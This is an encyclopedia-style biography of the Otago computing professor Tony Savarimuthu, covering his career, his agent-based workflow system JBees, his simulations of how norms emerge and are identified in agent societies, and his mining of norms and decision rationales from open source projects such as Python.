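# Tony Savarimuthu: career and research on social norms in software agents

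## From engineering in India to a professorship at Otago

Bastin Tony Roy Savarimuthu, who goes by Tony, is a professor in the School of Computing at the University of Otago in Dunedin, New Zealand. He mainly studies how a population of software agents comes to share social norms, or rules of behaviour, and how an agent that arrives later can work out those rules. He also studies the norms and decisions of software developers.

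A norm is a behaviour that members of a society expect of one another in a given situation. Visitors to a public park, for example, expect each other not to drop litter. If someone does, a stranger may rebuke them or the council may fine them. Both responses are sanctions, or negative reactions to breaking a norm. The rule against littering is a prohibition norm because it forbids an action. If visitors also expect dog owners to clean up after their dogs, that is an obligation norm, and the sanction is for failing to act.

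Suppose the visitors are programs in a simulated park. Each one is an agent, meaning it perceives its surroundings and chooses its own actions. Several interacting agents make up a multi-agent system. The system is normative if it has some way to represent, spread, detect, change or enforce norms, for instance if the agents can rebuke a litterer and remember rebukes they have seen.

A programmer could make littering impossible, but not when different people write the agents or when the agents have real freedom of action. In *Norm Emergence in Multi-agent societies*, Savarimuthu, Purvis and Cranefield point out that autonomous agents sometimes violate norms, so a system needs monitoring. Savarimuthu's doctoral thesis, *Mechanisms for norm emergence and norm identification in multi-agent societies* (2011), starts from the observation that most researchers had assumed agents know the norms in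 advance, although norms that no designer specified may emerge in an open society. His example of an open society was Second Life, an online virtual world.

### Degrees and posts

According to his University of Otago profile, Savarimuthu took an honours degree in chemical engineering at the Birla Institute of Technology and Science (BITS) in Pilani, Rajasthan, between 1996 and 2000. He stayed on for a master's degree in software systems, which he finished in 2002, and worked as a teaching assistant while he studied. From July 2002 to August 2003 he worked in Chennai as both a software engineer at Coralgrid Software and a part-time assistant lecturer at the BITS centre there.

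He began a PhD in Otago's Department of Information Science in 2003 and completed it in 2011. Eight years is long for a doctorate, but he taught for nearly all of that time, as a teaching assistant from December 2003, a teaching fellow from February 2004 and a lecturer from March 2006. During this time he was also one of three supervisors of another PhD, on self-organising groups of agents, which ran from 2006 to 2011, according to an older University of Otago profile.

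His thesis was about how norms emerge and how an agent identifies them. The Otago Business School lists it as one of its two exceptional theses for 2011 and names Maryam Purvis as the primary supervisor. A thesis qualifies only if all three examiners agree that it is in the top 10% of theses examined and that its content, originality, expression and accuracy are exceptional.

Otago promoted Savarimuthu to senior lecturer in February 2013, to associate professor in February 2017 and to professor in February 2023. On 1 August 2023 the university merged his department, Information Science, with Computer Science to form the School of Computing, and moved Information Science from the Division of Commerce to the Division of Sciences. The university said it merged the departments because they overlapped in research and teaching, and because its divisional structure had kept them from combining their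 strengths.

Money was also a factor. The Otago Daily Times reported in *Seven more jobs set to be cut by uni* that a restructure of the new school began two weeks after the merger and ended in a decision to cut seven full-time-equivalent academic posts, which would leave 22 permanent academic positions. Richard Barker, the pro-vice-chancellor for sciences, said the two departments had been competing for a shrinking pool of students. Savarimuthu kept his chair throughout, and his staff profile still lists his department as Information Science.

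### Three collaborators

Martin Purvis, Maryam Purvis and Stephen Cranefield, all of Information Science at Otago, co-wrote much of Savarimuthu's work up to the early 2010s. Publication lists often shorten both Purvises' names to "Purvis, M." Where a list gives middle initials, "M. A." is Maryam and "M. K." is Martin. Savarimuthu's page on the computer science bibliography dblp, *Bastin Tony Roy Savarimuthu*, gives their first names in full, which is enough to tell them apart in most of the remaining cases.

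Maryam Purvis worked on workflow systems, the subject of Savarimuthu's first papers, and later worked with him on norms. Besides supervising his thesis, she supervised several student projects with him and co-edited his first volume of conference papers. Martin Purvis worked on distributed information systems and the software platforms on which agents run. He co-authored most of the early norm papers and was the primary supervisor of several doctoral students whom Savarimuthu co-supervised.

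Cranefield has the most direct background in artificial intelligence of the three. According to his University of Otago profile, he took a first degree in mathematics at Otago and a PhD in the Department of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh, then took up a post in Information Science at Otago in 1994. He sits on the board of the foundation behind AAMAS, the main international conference on multi-agent systems, and has repeatedly co-chaired its workshop on norms and institutions. His collaboration with Savarimuthu is the longest-running of the three, and includes the workflow papers in 2005, the first norm papers in 2007 and the language-model papers from 2024 onwards.

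### Agents that run a business process, 2004–2006

A workflow management system is software that takes a business process, such as filling an order, and routes each step to the person or machine that should do it. The Otago group was building such systems before Savarimuthu arrived. In *An Adaptive Distributed Workflow System Framework*, Purvis, Purvis and Lemalu (2000) combined distributed software with coloured Petri nets, a kind of diagram that a computer can execute. The group's later system, JBees, also predates him. Fleurke, Ehrler and Maryam Purvis described its architecture in *JBees* in 2003. Savarimuthu's contribution began in 2004 with the parts of JBees that monitor and control running work.

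Ehrler, Fleurke and colleagues (2005) give the fullest account of JBees in *Agent-based workflow management systems (WfMSs)*, with Savarimuthu as fourth author. They criticised commercial systems as rigid and centralised, which suited manufacturing better than electronic commerce, where processes keep changing. JBees splits the work of running a workflow among seven kinds of agent and describes the workflow as a coloured Petri net.

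Such a net has four ingredients:

- **Places**, drawn as circles, hold tokens.
- **Tokens** are markers that carry data, such as the details of one order. (The data values are the "colours".)
- **Transitions**, drawn as squares, stand for actions. In a workflow, a transition can be a task.
- **Arcs** connect places to transitions and carry expressions that determine which tokens a transition needs.

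A transition can fire when its input places hold the right tokens and any guard, an extra condition attached to the transition, is true. Firing changes the number, location or values of the tokens in the connected places. The group preferred this notation because it defines mathematically, without ambiguity, what a model does when it runs, and because it represents states as well as events. Another reason was that analysts have established techniques for finding deadlocks and dangling tasks in a net.

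Ehrler and colleagues illustrate the system with an order for a book. After someone enters the order, the stock check and the customer's credit check run in parallel. If the results are good, shipping and billing also run in parallel, and the system archives the outcome in case the customer complains later. The first task, order entry, passes through JBees like this:

1. The management agent, which is the human manager's interface, creates a new process agent for this one order and gives it the Petri net.
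2. The process agent fetches the task definitions from a storage agent. Each definition lists the roles that can do the task; order entry needs a "processor".
3. The process agent puts a job token in the net's starting place, which activates the order-entry transition.
4. It then asks a resource broker agent for a processor. The broker sends a request to a resource agent, which represents one worker or one machine, and the resource agent can accept or decline.
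5. If the resource agent accepts, the broker returns its name, and the process agent sends it the information directly. If the broker finds nobody, the process agent can try another broker, or wait and ask again.
6. The worker does the task and the resource agent returns the result. The software that executes the net then moves on to the next transition, and the cycle repeats.

The remaining two kinds of agent are monitor agents, which collect the start and finish times of every action, and control agents, which compare such data with criteria that the manager has set. For example, if the manager has specified that no order should take more than twice the average time, a control agent sends a warning when one does.

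The harder problem was changing a process while orders were already moving through it. Suppose the company decides that billing must wait until shipping is done. New orders can use the new net. For an order in progress, JBees computes the region of the old net that the change affects, which includes the elements that differ between the two nets and anything that runs in parallel with them. If the order's token is outside this region, its process agent switches to the new net. If the token is inside, a person has to choose between finishing under the old rules, restarting, waiting until the token reaches a safe spot, and moving it by hand. In the book example, an order is safe to move until the approval step has fired. The algorithm came from Martin Fleurke's master's thesis at the University of Twente and improved on an earlier one by the Dutch workflow researcher Wil van der Aalst. The process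 is manageable because each order has its own process agent, so changing one order doesn't affect the others.

Savarimuthu next let the agents use web services, programs that other organisations make available over a network. In *Integrating Web Services with Agent Based Workflow Management System (WfMS)*, Savarimuthu, Purvis and colleagues (2005) wrapped each service in its own agent, so that the rest of JBees could message it like any other agent. Their example is diamond processing. A job token carries the web address of a description of the service. A resource agent reads the description and generates the code for a new web service agent, which then retrieves the details of a batch of stones. Each stone gets its own token. An "assorter" agent decides whether the stone needs more work and, if so, assigns it to an agent for laser cutting, polishing or another treatment. Once a stone is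 finished, the web service agent prices it by colour, clarity, cut and carat weight. In *Agent Based Web Service Composition*, Savarimuthu, Purvis and Purvis (2006) then combined services within a supply chain.

The evidence for how good JBees was is thin by the standards of a product, though fairly normal for a research prototype. In *Evaluation of a multi-agent based workflow management system*, Purvis, Savarimuthu and Purvis checked what the system could express by comparing it with published lists of workflow patterns and communication patterns, and concluded that it supported them. The book and diamond examples show that the mechanisms fit together, but neither involves a trial in a working company or a measured comparison with a commercial system. Ehrler and colleagues also left to future work the formal analysis of properties such as which states a process can reach, one of the advertised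 benefits of Petri nets.

The JBees agents had little need for norms because their designers had specified which agent sends which message to which other agent. Even a resource agent's freedom to decline a request was part of the protocol. Savarimuthu's first papers on norms, published in 2007, concern societies in which nobody has specified the agents' interactions in advance.

### Later roles and the inaugural lecture

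Savarimuthu directs Otago's Software Engineering programme and the Business Analytics minor at the Otago Business School. For years he ran COMP 101, the introductory course in information science. More recently, according to his *About me* page, he has coordinated the introductory data science course. He has also done a little research on teaching. In 2005 he worked under a university grant on active learning in large lectures, and co-wrote a paper on having students program in pairs and threes.

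His university profile lists nine completed PhDs that he supervised. He was primary supervisor for three, joint primary supervisor for one and co-supervisor for the other five. Two of the nine theses later joined his own on the business school's exceptional list: Christopher Frantz's in 2015, on modelling institutions with agents, and Jithin Cheriyan's in 2022, on politeness norms in online software communities. Martin Purvis was Frantz's primary supervisor, and Savarimuthu was Cheriyan's.

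He has also co-edited five volumes of conference and workshop papers. The first, with Maryam Purvis, came from a 2008 conference on computer-mediated social networking in Dunedin. Two came from PRIMA, an international conference on multi-agent systems that met in Dunedin in 2013 and in Tokyo in 2018. The other two came from a 2020 workshop on agent-based simulation and from COINE 2022, a workshop on coordination, organisations, institutions, norms and ethics in multi-agent systems. COINE and its predecessor, COIN, published many of his own papers on norms.

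Savarimuthu gave his inaugural professorial lecture, "Code and connections: Creating socially-aware software ecosystems", on 1 October 2024, twenty months after his promotion. The University of Otago's announcement, *Inaugural Professorial Lecture*, describes "socially aware" software as programs, in robots for example, that can pick up ideas such as norms, trust and reputation from human social life and use them to cooperate with people or other agents. It also links this social theme to his software engineering research, which studies developers' social networks and how developers make decisions. The announcement calls socially aware software "futuristic", although he and Cranefield had published papers earlier in 2024 on using large language models, which produce text in answer to a prompt, to reason about norms.

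## How agents come to share norms and how a newcomer learns them, 2007–2016

The first half of Savarimuthu's 2011 thesis is about norm emergence and the second half is about norm identification. Papers on emergence began to appear in 2007. Work on identification continued after the thesis until 2016, when a method removed one of its main weaknesses.

### Copying a successful neighbour

The first experiments on norm emergence use the Ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide 100 dollars, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. An agent's proposal norm is the range of offers it will make, and its acceptance norm is the range it will accept.

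Savarimuthu, Purvis and colleagues (2007), in *How Do Norms Emerge in Multi-agent Societies?*, had two societies of 50 agents play against each other. The "selfish" society offered 1 to 30 dollars and accepted anything. The "benevolent" society offered 55 to 70 and accepted only 45 to 55, so it rejected very generous offers as well as low ones. As long as neither society changed, both earned well below the 50 dollars a game that fair splitting would have brought. The researchers then gave each society a normative adviser, an agent that collected everyone's successful offers after each round and moved the society's norm slightly towards them. The two societies' offers began to converge after about 80 rounds.

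In a second version, agents could ask a role model for advice and were free to ignore it. This worked about as well but lagged slightly in the early rounds. In *Mechanisms for Norm Emergence in Multi-Agent Societies* (2007), Savarimuthu and Purvis made the best-performing agent the role model, but one agent still advised its whole society.

In a review of research on norms in agent societies, Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget (2019) note that researchers generally separate norms from laws by who establishes them and how they are enforced. By that test, an adviser that issues one norm to every agent is close to a lawmaker, so a convincing case of norm emergence needs agents that find their own advisers.

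Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues (2008), in *Role Model Based Mechanism for Norm Emergence in Artificial Agent Societies*, built such a model. Each agent has neighbours in a social network, and a round goes like this:

1. Every agent plays a fixed number of games with each neighbour.
2. It picks the neighbour with the best results, which neighbours can see, and asks for advice.
3. That neighbour agrees or refuses according to its autonomy, a number between 0 and 1. With an autonomy of 0.4, it refuses four requests in ten. After a refusal, the agent asks its next-best neighbour.
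4. A neighbour that agrees becomes the agent's only leader and sends over its proposal norm.
5. The agent may ignore the advice, again depending on autonomy. Otherwise it moves part of the way towards the leader's norm. For example, an agent that offers 40 dollars and has a leader that offers 50 might go up to 42.

With 200 agents and an average of 10 links each, the whole society shared a norm by the sixth round. When every agent was linked to every other, it took three rounds. The group also compared random networks, in which any two agents are equally likely to be linked, with scale-free networks, in which a few hubs have very many links. They found no significant difference in how fast the norm spread, and attributed this to the similar distances between agents in the two kinds of network.

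The agents converged quickly, but the set-up made any other outcome unlikely. Every agent accepted only offers of 45 to 55 dollars, so the successful agents were those that offered about that much, and the rest came to do the same by copying them. The experiment is better evidence of how quickly a workable norm spreads than of which norm a society will choose. Other researchers on norm emergence have called this kind of result useful but limited in application, because each interaction involves only two agents.

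The model also has no sanctions. The group's later paper, *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies*, holds that breaking a norm draws sanctions, so by that standard the role model agents had settled on a convention rather than a norm. The paper also notes that much research on emergence does not distinguish between the two.

### When two societies meet

A fixed network is a poor model of a society that people join and leave. In *Norm emergence in agent societies formed by dynamically changing networks* (2008), Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues represented agents as particles moving around a square box, a model borrowed from physics. When two particles collide, they form a link and move off in random directions. The more links a particle has, the faster it travels, so popular agents meet even more agents. Each particle has a limited lifetime, after which a new one with no links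 replaces it. The group ran the role model mechanism on this changing network.

Whether every agent came to share a norm depended on how long agents lived. In a society of 100 agents, a maximum lifetime of 150 time steps led to a norm that everyone shared, while maximums of 50 and 100 did not. Agents with short lives collide too rarely to join up into one large cluster, and a norm can't spread between agents that no path connects.

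The group merged two societies by putting them in adjoining boxes and removing the wall. One society had developed a selfish norm of offering 35 to 45 dollars, and the other a benevolent norm of offering 55 to 65. With a maximum lifetime of 100, each society had fully adopted its own norm before the group removed the wall at about step 200. The two norms then stayed close to an even split until about step 325, when the selfish norm took over. A different norm could win when the group repeated the run, so the result doesn't show that selfish norms have an advantage. With a maximum lifetime of 50, neither society had fully adopted its norm before the merger, and both norms survived.

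The group also tried a small, tightly knit selfish society of 25 agents against a loosely connected benevolent one of 75. At a lifetime of 50, the societies did not converge on a norm. At 100, the benevolent norm stayed ahead but did not reach everyone. At 200, it prevailed completely, mainly because the larger society had more undecided agents, who adopted its norm.

### Adding punishment

In *Social norm emergence in virtual agent societies*, Savarimuthu, Purvis and colleagues added sanctions. In their simulated park, 50 agents litter and 50 do not. A litterer gains half a point each time and an agent that keeps the park clean loses half a point, but every ten acts of littering make the park slightly less useful to everyone. Some of the non-litterers punish litterers they meet, at some loss to themselves. The more stubborn a litterer is, the more punishments it takes before it stops.

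All the agents stopped littering when 10% or 25% of them were punishers and punishing only slightly lowered the punisher's score, but all of them ended up littering when 5% were punishers. With 25% punishers, the norm against littering took hold when each punishment lowered the punisher's score by 0.1 or 1 point. When each one took 10 points, the punishers' scores fell so low that they began to litter too.

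In one variant, agents could learn the state of the park from a shared source such as a newspaper, and when the park got bad enough, other non-litterers could start punishing too. The norm could then be established with only 5% regular punishers. The group agreed with the political scientist Robert Axelrod that social norms work best against small offences that take few resources to punish, and that laws suit offences that take more.

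In a 2011 survey of simulation research, Savarimuthu and Cranefield arranged mechanisms like these into a norm life cycle. It starts with creation, when a designer, a leader or a "norm entrepreneur" proposes a norm. In the identification stage, individual agents recognise the norm. It spreads through advice or imitation, for instance, and is enforced through sanctions or loss of reputation. It emerges when enough of the society shares it. Researchers disagree about how much is enough. The target was 100% in the role model papers, but others have settled for 90% or less.

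The role model work covers how norms emerge and spread, and the littering simulation adds enforcement. The second half of the thesis covers how agents identify norms.

### Learning a prohibition by watching

*Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* illustrates the problem with a newcomer to a park in Second Life who has finished a drink and is holding the empty cup. She doesn't know whether she can drop it for a robot to collect or must find a bin, or whether the rule will be the same in the next park, or in this one next month.

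The group's solution starts from sanctions. A newcomer may not know the rules, but it can notice when somebody gets told off and look for the reason. Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues (2010), in *Norm Identification in Multi-agent Societies*, describe an architecture in which an agent does the following:

1. It records the events it sees, with the order, the action and the agents involved.
2. It picks out sanctions, such as a yell or a disapproving shake of the head, and stores them separately.
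3. It takes the last few events before each sanction and searches them for actions, or sequences of actions, that keep recurring. These are its candidate norms.
4. It asks a nearby agent about the candidates one at a time, and adopts any that the neighbour confirms.

In their worked example, an observer has seen ten sanctions and looks at the three events before each. It first discards "move", because agents in a park move all the time. Eating, littering, and eating followed by littering each appear before all ten sanctions. The observer can't tell from these counts which one is the offence, since agents tend to litter after they eat. It asks a neighbour whether eating is prohibited and is told no, then asks about littering and is told yes.

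The search in step 3 is a form of association rule mining, which finds things in data that tend to occur together. The group adapted an existing algorithm, WINEPI, to find repeated actions as well, because a society might tolerate littering once and punish it the second time. Savarimuthu later applied the idea of mining norms to records left by human software developers.

### Learning an obligation from what is missing

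Obligations are harder to detect than prohibitions because, when an agent breaks an obligation, the record before the sanction lacks a required action rather than containing a forbidden one. Ordinary association rule mining finds only sequences that are present.

The group's Obligation Norm Inference algorithm avoids this problem by comparing agents who were sanctioned with agents who were not. In the example, restaurant waiters yell at customers who don't tip, and the observer knows what tipping is but not that anyone expects it. Savarimuthu put the simulation code for *Obligation norm identification in multi-agent societies* (2010) in a public archive.

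1. The observer divides its record into episodes, each covering the dealings between one customer and one waiter.
2. It separates the episodes that contain a sanction from those that do not.
3. It looks for what the sanctioned customers have in common. All of them paid and then departed.
4. Paying and departing can hardly be the offence if other customers do the same without trouble. So it searches the unsanctioned episodes for customers who also paid and then departed. In the example, two of the six match.
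5. It looks for longer sequences that those customers share. Both of them paid, tipped and departed. Tipping is what the sanctioned customers left out, so an obligation to tip after paying becomes a candidate norm.
6. It asks a nearby agent whether customers are obliged to tip after paying.

The last step is still necessary because the two customers also share a longer sequence of eating, paying, tipping and departing. The observer can't tell from the comparison alone whether the duty to tip depends on having eaten.

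The 2010 experiments used 50 agents: 25 customers who tipped, 21 who did not, and 4 waiters who punished some of the non-tippers. The further back an agent looked, the more often it identified tipping as the only candidate norm. When it considered only the last event before a sanction, tipping was the sole candidate in 5% of inferences, one of several in 65%, and missed in 30%. The share with tipping as the sole candidate rose to 30% with two events, 55% with three and 85% with five.

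These percentages come from 20 inferences at each setting, so the 5% is a single inference. The trend is clear enough, but the exact figures are unreliable. Looking back ten events brought no further improvement because at most five events can precede a sanction in this restaurant, a limit the programmers knew but a real newcomer would not.

An agent can partly make up for this by adjusting its own settings. An agent needed 99 attempts to find the norm when its memory was fixed at five events, and 28 when it could lengthen its memory after each failure. Agents also identified the norm faster when they could see further or consult more neighbours.

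The agents could also unlearn the norm. After the waiters stopped punishing at step 300, agents began to drop the norm at step 400, and none held it by step 500. The waiters started punishing again at step 600. Some agents had found the norm again by step 700, and all of them had by step 850.

By 2010, Savarimuthu's work had not yet covered conditional norms. For example, one society may expect a tip of 10% and another a tip of 20%, and an agent that has only learned "tip" will get into trouble in the society that expects 20%. By the time of the thesis, Savarimuthu could show an agent identifying conditional norms too.

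### What the method takes for granted

The procedure depends on recognising sanctions. The simulated agents already know that a yell is a sanction, but real disapproval is often a sarcastic remark or a silence. The group acknowledged that recognising sanctions is a difficult problem in itself, and Savarimuthu returned to it after 2024 using language models.

Another weakness is that the agent needs a neighbour who knows the norm and answers truthfully. The group argued that an agent that has already narrowed down the candidate norms is harder to fool than one that simply asks what the rules are. This seems right, but it doesn't help much if the neighbour lies about the candidate itself. As defences against lying, the group suggested asking several neighbours or breaking the suspected norm on purpose to see what happens, but left both for future work.

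The method also stops once the agent knows the norm. The 2010 architecture has a component for deciding whether to obey a norm and whether to punish others who break it. The group mentions selfish agents who would comply only when an enforcer is around, but puts this component outside the paper's scope. The restaurant work leaves out what an agent loses by punishing another. So the experiments show that agents can learn a norm, but not whether learning it makes a society run better.

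The method's most serious problem is that it works worst where a norm is so firmly established that nearly everyone complies, because an agent that sees no sanctions concludes that there is no norm. That conclusion was right when the waiters stopped punishing, but the agent would reach the same one in a restaurant where every customer tips.

### Learning from compliance as well

Felipe Meneguzzi in Brazil and Nir Oren in Scotland had developed a method in which an observer works out what other agents are trying to do and notes which states they always reach or always avoid on the way. It has the opposite weakness, because in its simplest form it works only if every agent complies. A version that tolerated violations used too much memory to be practical.

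The two groups joined forces. In 2016, Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, with Savarimuthu as fourth author, presented a method that learns from both compliance and violation. The agents travel through a graph from a starting point to a goal. A norm can require or forbid visiting a given point, either always or only after some other point. For each possible norm, the observer keeps the odds that this norm holds, compared with the hypothesis that there are no norms. After every observation it updates them:

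new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation if the norm holds ÷ probability of the observation if there are no norms)

For example, suppose that agents travel from A to D through either B or C, and that they obey norms 90% of the time and otherwise choose a route at random. If there are no norms, half of the journeys go through C. If there is a norm against visiting B, 95% do. Each journey the observer sees through C therefore multiplies the odds of that norm by 0.95 ÷ 0.5, or 1.9, and five in a row multiply them by about 25. A journey through B multiplies them by 0.1. The observer can learn the norm this way without seeing a sanction.

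The method compares each norm with "no norms" instead of dividing 100% among all the candidates because candidates can overlap. In this example, forbidding B has the same effect as requiring C.

The observer also updates a norm's odds when it sees a sanction. The method allows for the chance that a violation goes unnoticed, or is noticed but not punished, and that an agent punishes another out of malice or for breaking a purely personal rule. An unjustified punishment is therefore weak evidence for a norm, and later observations can outweigh it. The observer chooses which norms to follow by their odds, so it no longer has to rely on what a neighbour tells it.

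Cranefield and colleagues found that agents could comply with the norms after relatively few observations, and that their method outperformed existing ones. However, the observer needs to know, at least roughly, what plans other agents might be following. That is reasonable for passengers on a bus network with a public timetable, but much less so for strangers in an open virtual world. The method also considers only one norm at a time and still assumes that the observer can recognise a sanction.

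Researchers who model how people infer norms have since described research on the question as scarce and cited the 2010 and 2016 work as among the few simulation studies of it. Some later work on norm learning in groups of agents also takes a Bayesian approach, in which each agent updates the probability of every potential norm as it watches the others.

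## Norms and decisions in software communities, and applied AI projects, 2013–2026

From 2013, Savarimuthu looked for norms in the archives of open source software projects, at first with Hoa Khanh Dam of the University of Wollongong in Australia. Anyone can read an open source project's code and propose changes, and contributors who may never meet argue in public emails, bug reports and comments. These records are messier than his simulations, where agents could identify a sanction because he had specified what one looked like.

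### Norms in code, emails and bug reports

In *Mining Software Repositories for Social Norms* (2015), Dam, Savarimuthu and colleagues distinguished norms from conventions by whether people penalise those who break them, the same test used in the work on simulated agents. In a software project, the penalty might be rejected code, a critical email or a loss of reputation.

They first tested whether three projects complied with 15 coding conventions, using Checkstyle, a program that checks Java code for style. They found 16,172 violations in the text editor JEdit, 10,004 in the diagramming tool ArgoUML and 147,268 in the server software GlassFish. More than half of the violations in JEdit and GlassFish were lines of over 80 characters. Imports from forbidden packages were rarer, with 38 in GlassFish and none in the other two projects.

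Dam and colleagues suggested that such differences may reflect how strictly a community enforces each convention. This may be true, but the counts don't account for a program having far more lines than imports, which gives developers far more chances to break the line-length rule. The counts also don't show whether anyone minded the violations.

Emails are better evidence of what people object to. The group ran a text-mining tool on 31,574 messages that developers of the Python programming language sent to their mailing list between 2011 and 2013. About 15% of the messages contained a vote on a norm or an agreement to one, and the tool extracted 3,751 norms from them. One forbids public discussion of a security flaw until the project has officially announced a fix. Another lets core developers, the trusted inner group, submit small fixes without a code review. Core developers proposed the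 vast majority of the norms, and most discussions ended in a vote or an agreement.

The total of 3,751 norms is about four for every five relevant emails, which seems like a lot for one project in three years. The group didn't report how many were duplicates or how many a human reader would accept, so the total is best treated as a count of candidate norms.

A year later the group did compare a tool with human judgement. Avery, Dam and colleagues, in *Externalization of Software Behavior by the Mining of Norms*, built Norms Miner, which reads bug reports. It assumes that a report contains at most one norm and looks for it in three steps:

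1. It picks the sentence most likely to contain the norm. It favours long, early sentences that resemble the report's title or use words like "should" and "must", and marks down questions and fragments of code.
2. It decides whether the sentence concerns an obligation or a prohibition, and whether that norm already exists or is a proposal for the future.
3. It breaks the sentence into a subject, an action, an object and any condition. For example, if a certain file changes (condition), Ant (subject) should regenerate (action) new copies (object).

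The group used reports about Ant, a tool for building software, to design the rules for step 1, then applied those rules unchanged to Eclipse, a programming environment. Two outside evaluators supplied the correct answers.

| | Ant | Eclipse |
|---|---|---|
| Reports examined | 178 | 94 |
| Right sentence chosen | 83% | 45% |
| Right type of norm assigned | 74% | 44% |
| Correct norms among those finally extracted | 25 of 33 | 9 of 10 |
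| Share of all norms found | 15% | 14% |

The tool was usually right when it produced a norm, but it missed about six in every seven norms. Avery and colleagues attributed the misses to the grammar software, which had been trained on edited newspaper articles and parsed jargon and broken English poorly. The tool chose the right sentence much less often for Eclipse, which they attributed to different reporting styles in the two communities. These wrong choices also explain most of its errors in classifying Eclipse norms by type, since it could hardly classify a norm correctly from the wrong sentence.

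Nearly all the extracted norms concerned how the software should behave, not how people should. For example, engineers would normally call "Ant should regenerate new copies" a requirement. Unlike the simulated agents, which watched how others reacted, the tool analyses only what people write, so it can't detect whether anyone enforces a norm.

### How Python decides what to change

Python's developers propose changes to the language in documents called Python Enhancement Proposals (PEPs). Until July 2018, Python's creator, Guido van Rossum, made the final decision on each proposal as Benevolent Dictator For Life (BDFL), though he could appoint a delegate to decide a particular one.

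Savarimuthu's work on norms led him to study Python Enhancement Proposals (PEPs). In *Exploring Decision-Making Processes in Python* (2016), Keertipati, Licorish and Savarimuthu treated PEPs as a way that norms become policy. The official documentation listed eight states that a PEP can pass through, such as "draft" and "accepted", but the three researchers found 13 in the project's records.

In a PhD under Savarimuthu, Pankajeshwara Sharma studied why some drafts are accepted and others rejected. The resulting thesis was *People and processes during decision-making in open source software communities* (2021). *Extracting Rationale for Open Source Software Development Decisions* (Sharma, Savarimuthu and Stanger, 2021) gives the main answer. In that paper, "rationale" means how the community reached a decision, for instance by consensus or by decree, and not the technical case for it.

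They collected 1,553,564 emails from six Python mailing lists, covering March 1995 to 12 July 2018, the day van Rossum resigned as BDFL. Of these, 91,311 mentioned a PEP by number or title, or were replies to one that did. By the end of the period the community had accepted 152 PEPs and rejected 96. Sharma spent three months full-time reading the emails about these 248 PEPs and marked 300 sentences that gave a rationale, and Savarimuthu checked them all.

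The sentences covered only 193 of the 248 PEPs. For the other 55, nobody had explicitly written down how the community reached the decision. This was much more common for accepted PEPs (45 of 152) than for rejected ones (10 of 96), perhaps because people feel they owe an explanation when they reject a proposal.

Sharma and colleagues sorted the decisions into 11 rationales. These were the five most common:

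| Rationale | What happened | PEPs |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | The community agreed to accept or reject | 57 |
| Lazy consensus | Nobody objected when invited to | 43 |
| Inept PEP | The proposal had a basic problem, such as too little benefit | 42 |
| BDFL decree | Van Rossum decided regardless of the community's view | 17 |
| BDFL pronouncement after no consensus | Van Rossum settled a disagreement | 15 |

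In *Influence of Roles in Decision-Making during OSS Development*, Sharma, Savarimuthu and Stanger (2021) found that when the community had reached a collective view, Van Rossum or his delegate followed it 99% of the time. The exception was PEP 326, which Van Rossum rejected even though most people wanted it, commenting that "Python is not a democracy". When the community was split, he accepted 15 PEPs and rejected 10.

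### Finding the reasons automatically

Three months of reading is a lot to ask of anyone who wants to repeat the exercise, so the group built Rationale Miner. It gives every sentence about a PEP a score on each of 13 clues, adds up the scores and ranks the sentences. Some of the clues are:

- **Wording.** A sentence scores if it combines a proposal, a decision and a reason, as in "the PEP was rejected due to the lack of an overwhelming majority".
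- **Grammar.** A sentence scores 0.9 if it contains a telling combination of subject, verb and object, such as "consensus is reached".
- **Timing.** Messages sent close to the recorded date of the decision score more.
- **Author.** A message from van Rossum or his delegate scores 0.9, one from the PEP's author 0.6 and one from an ordinary user 0.
- **Negation.** Words such as "may" and "should not" cost 0.8, because they are typical of earlier discussion.

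The group removed the clues one at a time to see which mattered. The grammar and wording clues helped most. Knowing who wrote the message made almost no difference, which is surprising for a project in which one person had the final say.

Rationale Miner can rank either single sentences or whole messages. Ranking messages works better, partly because one message can contain several of the sentences that Sharma marked. The table shows how many of those sentences Rationale Miner captured.

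| | Accepted PEPs | Rejected PEPs |
|---|---|---|
| In the top-ranked message | 20% | 47% |
| In the top 5 messages | 61% | 74% |
| In the top 10 messages | 74% | 86% |
| In the top 10 when ranking sentences | 53% | 60% |

This is good enough for a search tool, where a person reads the first page of results, but not for a tool that reports the reason on its own. The scores are probably somewhat inflated, since the group adjusted the weights of the clues using the same 300 sentences it then used to test the tool.

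Some of the tool's misses are understandable. It missed one developer's warning that "if you don't spot the loony now, we'll have to live with it forever" because the sentence matches none of the patterns, although a human can see that it invites objections and is therefore a case of lazy consensus. Timing was a more common problem, because people sometimes explained a decision months, or in extreme cases two years, before or after it was recorded. In four cases the tool found a better sentence than Sharma had.

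The group also showed its list of rationales to a prominent core developer who had served on Python's steering council. He replied that it "looks good", which the group took as showing that the rationales were accurate. One favourable reply from an insider supports that but doesn't prove it. The developer also thought council members could use such a tool to check their impressions of how decisions get made against the record.

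### Was the dictator following or leading?

The study of roles covered all 466 PEPs, including those that never reached a decision. Ordinary contributors wrote about as many PEPs as core developers did, but contributors made the final decision on only two. Delegates decided 51 PEPs, about half of which were discussed mostly on a separate list for Python's packaging tools.

Van Rossum took part in the discussion of 406 of the 415 PEPs that were his to decide, and of 48 of the 51 that he delegated. He sent 7,757 messages about the first group, more than any other individual. Sharma and colleagues also mapped who wrote to whom and calculated each participant's betweenness centrality, which measures how often someone lies on the shortest path between two others. Van Rossum came second, behind the PEP authors, when the decision was his. When a delegate decided, the delegates came second and van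 Rossum ranked below several other developers. The study counted all PEP authors as a single participant, which makes their first place less meaningful.

The group concluded that van Rossum mostly ratified views that the community, mainly its core developers, had already formed. The 99% agreement rate fits this, but he was also one of the most active participants in the discussions, so he may have created some of the consensus he followed. The agreement rate doesn't distinguish consensus he created from consensus he only followed. Delegates always sided with the community, but they mostly handled the less controversial proposals.

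It is unclear how much of this applies to other projects. The group says Rationale Miner suits only communities that make decisions similarly to Python, such as the Java community, which modelled its enhancement proposals on PEPs. It believes the approach could be extended to Linux and Perl, but had tested it on neither. Norms Miner's trouble with Eclipse suggests that the clues would need reworking for each project. For the findings about roles, the group considers Python representative of projects that mix merit with one-person rule, but recommends studying others. Outside Python, dblp lists a 2021 paper by Savarimuthu, Sharma and two co-authors on influence in the Bitcoin community.

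The findings may not describe Python today, because an elected steering council has replaced van Rossum and three of the 11 rationales depend on having a BDFL. The emails also leave out anything developers settled in chat channels or on Twitter.

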